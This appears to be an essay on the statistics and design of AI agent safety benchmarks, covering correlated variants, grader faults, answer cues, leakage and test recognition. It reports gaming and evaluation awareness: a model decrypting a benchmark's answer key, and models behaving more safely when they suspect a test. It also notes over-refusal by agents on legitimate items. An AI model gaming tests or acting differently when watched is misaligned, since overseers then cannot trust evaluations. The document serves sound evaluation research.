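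Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this calculation. Kaur reanalysed a figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been four to twenty, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses.

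Kaur looked at nine such disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the results were correlated. Kaur proposes a short form that lists items including the unit of analysis, the number of failures, ρ, the effective number and the adjusted bound. The unit matters especially when a tester adapts each attempt to the agent's last answer. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial because they are not independent of one another.

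### Dividing the work between seeds and variants

More seeds always help more than the same number of extra variants, but they also take longer to write. If each seed takes time $c_s$ to write and each item in its family takes $c_v$ to check and run, the most informative family size for a fixed amount of time is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_v}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose a seed takes two hours and each item five minutes. With a ρ of 0.5, the best family size is about five. Forty families of ten would take 113 hours and be worth 73 independent items. In the same time, the builder could make 46 families of five, whose 230 items would be worth 77. The gain is small, so the family size need not be exact, but making families much larger than the best size wastes time. At a ρ of 0.74, as in GSM-Symbolic, the best size falls to about three.

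In Qiu's example, a team wants the standard deviation of its score on 100 maths problems to be no more than four points. Fifty templates with two problems each meet that target, with a predicted standard deviation of 3.9 points, while twenty templates with five problems each give 6.4. If the team had only twenty templates, writing more problems from them would hardly help. At the correlation in this example, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

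Qiu's pilot needed 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for one full evaluation, so a pilot is worth running only if the team will use the estimate many times. A team that has already tested earlier agents on the same items can use those results instead.

### If the seeds are the whole population

A builder might object that none of this applies to a set that covers everything of interest. If a company has exactly 40 payment procedures and writes one seed for each, the sample can't have missed any.

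The objection is correct for that company. Miller's method treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection, and here no such collection of seeds exists. Differences between families are then real differences between procedures. The only uncertainty comes from the choice of variants and the agent's varying behaviour, and the margin depends on

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{Sm}$$

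For the 40 families of ten, this gives ±2.1 points, which is even narrower than the ±2.9 for independent items.

If the seeds cover only part of a known list, Qiu applies a partial correction, multiplying the variance between sources by the share of the list that the sample leaves out. With seeds for 40 out of 50 procedures, the margin would be about ±3.6 points. Qiu saw this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where only ten repositories had enough tasks to be eligible. Samples of five tasks from each of eight of these repositories gave slightly steadier scores than 40 tasks drawn at random.

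Most builders of safety benchmarks want to make a broader claim, such as how safely an agent handles payments, including in situations that nobody wrote down. The 40 seeds are just the situations they thought of. If a different 40 written by a colleague would have served the same purpose, the seeds are a sample, and the margin of error should include the differences between seeds. A builder who prefers the narrower margin should say that it covers only the listed situations.

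### What variants measure well

A high ρ makes variants poor at estimating an overall failure rate but good at measuring the effect of a change within families. Suppose a builder gives all 40 seeds two wordings, polite and hurried, and compares the failure rates. Because each seed appears in both groups, its difficulty cancels out, and the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{S}$$

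With a failure rate of about 10% and a ρ of 0.5, the margin on the difference is ±9.3 points, compared with ±13.1 if the two groups used unrelated seeds. The same reasoning applies to the hints in AgentHarm, which has four forms of each task.

The builder also has to separate the effect of wording from the agent's ordinary inconsistency. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for 25 models acting as graders. Each model judged an item with one set of instructions, then again with the same instructions, and did the same with a reworded version. The researchers measured the cost of rewording as

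$$\text{agreement across wordings}-\text{agreement on identical wording}$$

Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when the models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they judged whether statements were true.

An inconsistent model can look stable on this measure. One version of DeepSeek gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the instructions were repeated exactly and 62.8% of the time when they were reworded. Rewording seemed to have no effect, but the ratings already changed on more than a third of the summaries when the instructions stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where agreement on identical wording was below 90%.

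The researchers also grouped the 25 models by developer, since models from one developer may share data and training methods. There were eight developers, one of which made seven of the models. Grouping made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times as large. Only two of the four tasks then showed an effect clearly above the researchers' two-point threshold, whereas all four would have if the models had been treated as independent.

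A builder should run each of the thirty Harlow wordings several times, because an agent that asks in 29 and pays in one may have made a random mistake. If it pays in nine out of ten further runs with that wording and never with the others, the wording is causing the payment.

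## Artefacts that variants inherit from their seed or generator

A margin of error that allows for families covers only random error. If a seed or generator puts the same accidental feature into many items, the score itself can be wrong, and adding variants will not correct it. Such a feature, called a shared artefact, may be a mistake in a grader or a phrase that gives away the right answer.

### One faulty seed, many wrong results

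Suppose a set has 40 seeds with ten variants each, and the grader shared by one seed's variants wrongly marks every run as a failure. An agent that should have passed all 400 items scores 97.5%. The loss of 2.5 points matters little for an agent that often fails, but it would make an agent with a true failure rate of 1% appear to fail about 3.5% of the time.

Separately written graders with the same error rate would produce as many bad items on average, but the number would vary less. If each grader has a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, a set of 400 items with 400 graders will nearly always have between four and sixteen bad items. If the set instead has 40 graders, each shared by a family of ten items, it has a 36% chance of having no bad items and about an 8% chance of having thirty or more.

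Comparing two agents does not always cancel the fault. In the earlier example, the grader accepts only a question to the user, although the agent can also ask the accounts team. An agent that asks the user passes all ten variants, and one that asks the accounts team fails all ten, although both are safe. If the same person wrote all 40 seeds with the same assumption, the gap between the two agents' scores could be far larger than 2.5 points.

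*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives an example of how much such faults can distort a result. The benchmark tests whether office agents check that a request is permitted, and it pairs each request that the agent should not carry out with a legitimate twin. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400, and a notice lowers the supervisor's limit from 100,000 to 50,000. The notice takes effect later in the legitimate twin but is already in force in the other item.

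Before the benchmark was final, GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 failed 53 runs of legitimate twins in one group of items. A model reviewer attributed only 15 of these failures to excessive caution and 35 to flaws in the items, mostly that the agent could not look up an approval amount or limit. After the 16 defective twins were repaired, three models completed them in 45 of 48 runs.

A fault can also be present in many test items and barely change the scores. The first version of the benchmark's grader had no check for harmful actions in 121 of the 188 twins, so an agent could finish the legitimate task, then do something forbidden, and still pass. On 47 test cases of this kind, the first grader was right in only four and a revised one in 41. But when Zhao and Lin regraded 20,022 runs, the verdict on harm changed in only 86, apparently because the agents seldom did the things that the first grader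 missed.

#### Dropping one family at a time

A builder can find influential families by recalculating the score without each family in turn. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 400 items, which are grouped into 40 families of ten. If it fails every item in four families, leaving out one of those four lowers the failure rate from 10% to 7.7%. The rate stays at 10% whichever family is left out if the agent fails one item in each. A family whose removal changes the score substantially is worth reading first, because either its grader is wrong or the agent has a real weakness there.

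Zhao and Lin checked how much a result depended on a few tasks in an experiment where they hid the records that would show whether an action was permitted. Six models took the restricted action in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly ruled it out, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. Four of the 27 tasks produced 61 of the 100 restricted actions. Removing the task that contributed most reduced the gap to 4.7 points, and removing all four reduced it to 1.8, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.3.

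The four tasks may still be sound. Three require a complete running total and the fourth requires consent from each person, so they may expose a specific weakness in handling incomplete records. The researchers also chose the four after seeing the results, and removing the tasks with the most failures will shrink almost any gap. Reporting the score with each family left out in turn, including families whose removal makes no difference, avoids this problem.

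### The generator's style

A language model that generates tests can introduce its own patterns even when every seed is sound. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) provided an early opportunity to measure this, with about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as power-seeking. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. The questions ask a model what it would do and give it no tools, but few agent benchmarks have large sets of both human-written and model-written tests on the same topics.

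If both sets measured the same thing, a model should give about the same answers to each. GPT-3.5's answers differed by 14 percentage points on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. Researchers ran the questions four times and found significant differences in 14 of the 16 categories. That result is less convincing than the size of the differences, because repeated runs show only how much answers vary on the same questions, not how much they would vary on new questions by the same authors.

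The largest gap was in the power-seeking category, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of human-written questions and 88% of model-written ones. However, the answer keys for some categories, including this one, turned out to be inverted. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the true figure would be 12% and the gap would be 13 points instead of 63.

The two sets also differed in form. All of the human-written questions and none of the model-written ones ended with "Answer:". A few model-written questions had hints beside the options indicating which one was correct. A simple classifier using the questions' embeddings could tell the two sets apart with 99% accuracy, although people who read random samples found this hard. The gap in answers could therefore come from topic, format, mistakes or a mixture of these.

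Regenerating the questions with a newer model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, reduced the gap to two or three points, but only after the prompts steered the generator towards topics taken from the human-written questions. The choice of topics therefore probably accounted for part of the original gap, and a better generator alone would not have removed it. The classifier could still separate the new questions from the human-written ones with 70% accuracy, so questions can differ detectably in style without changing the answers much.

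Matching the human-written questions was not the final aim. A model judge gave those questions an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the original model-written ones, and the finished replacement set left out the borrowed topics to allow a wider range. Agreement between two authors makes it less likely that a result depends on who wrote the test, but both can still be wrong.

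#### Regenerating with another model

An agent-test builder can check for this effect without writing a larger set. Instead of ten variants of each seed from one generator, the builder asks two generators for five each, with the same instructions, and runs the agents on all of them. As with the polite and hurried wordings, each seed's difficulty largely cancels out. With 40 seeds, a failure rate of 10% and a within-family correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the difference is

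$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.09\times0.5}{40\times5}}\approx4.2\text{ points}$$

A larger difference suggests that the choice of generator affects the score. The builder then has to read variants from both generators to find out why, since one may have written harder tests. A small difference doesn't show that the seeds are free of errors, because both generators would copy a mistake in a seed's grader.

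The check matters more when the agents under test include models from the generator's family. Agents running Claude models drafted the items for DEPUTYBENCH, and two of its twelve tested models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These acted safely in 96.3% and 93.8% of runs that called for restraint, while GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol both reached 99.1%. The Claude models therefore didn't rank first, but Claude's authorship could still have raised or lowered their scores by a few points. Only testing with items by another author could show whether it did.

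### Cues to the right action

When a generator writes tests with dangerous payments, it may add something that it leaves out of tests with ordinary ones, such as a tool for reporting concerns. An agent could then pass by stopping whenever it sees that tool, without checking the payees.

Even a careful minimal pair can contain a cue. In the Harlow pair, the item with two payees has a payee list one line longer than the other item's. If a builder makes forty pairs this way, the agent should ask in the longer item of every pair. Adding an unrelated supplier, such as Denby Printing, to the shorter list removes the cue without changing the right action.

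#### Predicting the answer from the wrong information

To search for cues, the builder can try to predict the safe action from information that should not reveal it:

1. Reduce each item to a single feature, such as its length or the names of its tools.
2. Train a simple classifier on all the families except one, using only that feature.
3. Predict "pay" or "ask" for each item in the family left out.
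4. Repeat for every family and count the correct predictions.

If half the items call for each action, a classifier given an uninformative feature should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 80% would mean that the feature helps predict the correct action. Leaving whole families out of training is important because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise each family instead of a general cue.

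The procedure can miss a cue inside minimal pairs. Items in different families may differ in length by hundreds of words, which would hide a one-line difference between the payee lists in a pair. The builder should therefore also check whether the same member of each pair is always longer.

#### Changing the cue

A cue that predicts the right action may have no effect on agents. To find out whether it does, the builder has to change the cue, keep the right action the same and run the agents again.

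Zhao and Lin tried this with several possible cues while developing their tasks. In one trial, they removed labels such as "confidential" and moved the deciding facts into ordinary records. In four of the six task families, GPT 6.1 Sol stopped and flagged 71 of 72 forbidden requests before the change and all 72 after it. Gemini 4 did so for 70 both times, and Seed 2.1 Pro's count fell from 64 of 73 to 59. This drop is weak evidence that Seed 2.1 Pro relied on the labels, because each figure comes from one run per item and the models' reasoning settings also changed.

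They also removed a tool for reporting security concerns. Seed 2.1 Pro stopped 19 of 27 forbidden requests with the tool, and 17, 20 and 20 in three rounds without it. The other two models stopped all 27 every time. The judge's instructions changed at the same time, but the results don't suggest that the tool had been prompting the models to stop.

In a later, better-controlled experiment, the researchers changed names, identifiers, the order of records and other details that had no bearing on permission in 28 tasks. They counted how often six models handled both items in a pair correctly. The average rate fell by 1.0 percentage point, with a 90% interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 1.3, so on average the models did not depend much on these details. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell by 5.4 points, so a builder should also check each agent separately.

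Some cues are easier to prevent than to detect. DEPUTYBENCH has 155 pairs in which the agent must look up the deciding fact, and in 115 of them the user's messages are identical character for character. A program that reads only the messages can do no better than guess on those 115. Two later items still had a shortcut, because the company directory was so small that the agent could work out the answer by elimination.

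### Signs that the agent is being tested

An agent may also notice that the whole situation is artificial. Expansion makes this worse because one clue can appear in hundreds of items. If the generator gives every invoice the number 12345, an agent that finds this suspicious once may find it suspicious throughout the set. The effect on the score depends on how often agents recognise a test and whether they then behave differently. There is much clearer evidence on how often they recognise a test than on whether their behaviour changes.

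#### How often agents recognise a test

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, used a classifier to look for suspicion in the models' visible reasoning during hazardous tasks. The classifier found suspicion in 19% of single-turn tests and 6% of closed-loop tests, in which the model acts and then receives new information from the environment. A classifier from a different model family gave similar rates.

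Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The reasoning summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 contained none, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion. The figures of 19% and 6% are therefore weak evidence about language models in general. Realistic images also seem to matter less than one might expect, because the models seldom remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

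Zhao and Lin looked for signs that agents suspected a test in office tasks, and their judge found none in 13,326 runs. A keyword search found one case, in which an agent called the rows of its own table "sample/test data". To make the environments convincing, the researchers had given each original task its own fictitious company and filled the agent's workspace with notes and months of command history. A program searched every build for words such as "sandbox" and "mock", and stopped the first build after finding nine.

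This care may well have helped, but the zero is not directly comparable with *SayDo*'s 19%. The office-task judge read the agents' messages and tool calls, and an agent can suspect a test without saying so to the user.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*SayDo* found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they voiced suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of those in which it did not. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the suspicion itself may have had no effect.

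Even if suspicion caused the whole 15-point difference, it would lower the overall unsafe rate by only about three points if the model were suspicious in 19% of episodes, and by about one point at 6%. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the correct response might be to refuse, but it then carried out the hazardous instruction.

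*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. One experiment it cites provides stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed what the models knew, by training them on made-up documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test, so counting only the runs in which an agent voices suspicion could miss much of the effect.

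A clearer case of recognition leading to action comes from a test of web research. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that after ordinary searches failed, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice and made 16 further attempts across 1,266 problems. This was cheating on a test of ability, so it does not show whether the same model would be more careful with a supplier's payment if it suspected a test.

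More realistic scenarios can make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, as Anthropic's changes to Petri did. But those changes also hid some opportunities for bad behaviour, so either effect could explain a change in the models' behaviour.

A cleaner test would change only the suspected clue. The builder could give realistic invoice numbers to a random half of each seed's variants, leave 12345 in the rest, and compare the two halves within each family. The comparison should include every run, whether or not the agent mentions a test. If agents pay the wrong Harlow more often when the clue is gone, the clue was making them look safer than they are.

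### Development and test items with the same origin

A safeguard tuned on some variants of a seed may pass the others without handling any new hazard. If a builder splits an augmented set into development and test items one item at a time, most test items will have a sibling among the development items. With families of ten and a random fifth of the items used for development, the share is

$$1-0.8^9\approx87\%$$

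To prevent this, the builder has to put each family wholly on one side.

AgentHarm's split follows this rule. Andriushchenko and colleagues assigned 10% of the behaviours to validation, 60% to a public test and 30% to a private test, which divides the 110 base tasks into 11, 66 and 33. Each base task has four forms, so the parts contain 44, 264 and 132 tasks. Keeping families together also means that each part provides less information than its task count suggests. If the four forms of a task have a correlation of 0.5, the 132 private tasks provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

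The researchers have never sent the private tasks to a public model service, so that developers cannot train on them by accident. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, the public ones may have been in its training data. But the same team wrote both sets, so the private tasks can't reveal a hazard the whole team overlooked.

For their follow-up study, Zhao and Lin made 29 new items from their original tasks and froze them before any tested model ran them, so they could not adjust the items to suit the results. They still write that these variants are not an "independently authored holdout", because they have the same origins as the existing benchmark and were drafted by the same family of models. A third study took 26 of its 28 tasks from those 29 items and the other two from the original set. Agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker confirmation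 than it would be if each had used a separate set of tasks.

Tested models can also influence a benchmark before it is finished. During development, three of the twelve tested models (GPT 6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Seed 2.1 Pro) tried versions of 77 of the 79 base items, while four others tried none. The researchers changed nine items after GPT 6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 failed the legitimate twins. Many of these changes were probably needed, but they fixed only the faults these two models had run into, so a model that ran into a different fault would still lose marks for it.

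#### Holding out whole tasks when testing a grader

Graders need the same separation between development and held-out examples. Zhao and Lin tested theirs on 541 examples of agent behaviour with known verdicts, which were written by a model-driven process and split by task. The revised grader made one mistake on the 257 development examples (0.4%) and 18 on the 284 held-out examples (6.3%). The held-out figure is better to publish, although the examples were deliberately difficult and the grader's error rate on ordinary runs could be quite different.

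Zhang and colleagues trained the Agent-SafetyBench grader on 4,000 trajectories from running two agents on all 2,000 cases. They measured its accuracy on 200 trajectories from a third agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, but apparently on the same cases. The 91.5% accuracy therefore shows how well the grader handles a new agent in a familiar situation, which is a less demanding test than an unfamiliar situation would be.

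The grader's accuracy may be lower on unfamiliar situations. This affects SafeAudit, because Chen and colleagues used the grader on hundreds of newly generated cases. Holding out a tenth of the 2,000 cases, with all their trajectories, would have given a better estimate of its accuracy on new cases.

### Benchmarks that share material

If two benchmarks both rate an agent as safe, the second result adds less when the benchmarks share material. About 676 of Agent-SafetyBench's 2,000 cases (34%) are revised from cases in R-Judge, AgentDojo, GuardAgent, ToolEmu, ToolSword and InjecAgent. That count excludes 200 chat items built from questions in AdvBench, a set with many near-duplicates.

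Suppose a developer improves an agent only on the reused cases, raising its pass rate on them from 40% to 70%. Its score on Agent-SafetyBench rises by about ten points, and its scores on the older benchmarks probably rise too. A reader could mistake these gains for independent evidence of improvement, although they all come from the same reused cases.

When GPT-4o helped write cases, its prompts used existing cases as examples, so a pattern in the older cases could have carried over to the new ones too, despite the new environments and manual review.

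InjecAgent draws on ToolEmu's tools, and according to Zhao and Lin's survey of test environments, ConVerse, a benchmark of conversations between agents, takes its simulated user environment from ToolEmu. A quirk in ToolEmu could therefore affect results on InjecAgent, ConVerse and Agent-SafetyBench, as well as on ToolEmu itself.

If every item came with a record of its source, readers could check for inherited artefacts by scoring the reused and new cases separately and seeing whether the agents still rank in the same order. A stronger check is to have people who have not seen the original seeds write a small set of tests, by hand or with a different generator. Thirty independent items would give a margin of error of about ±11 points at a failure rate of 10%, which is too wide to confirm a score precisely but narrow enough to reveal a large artefact.
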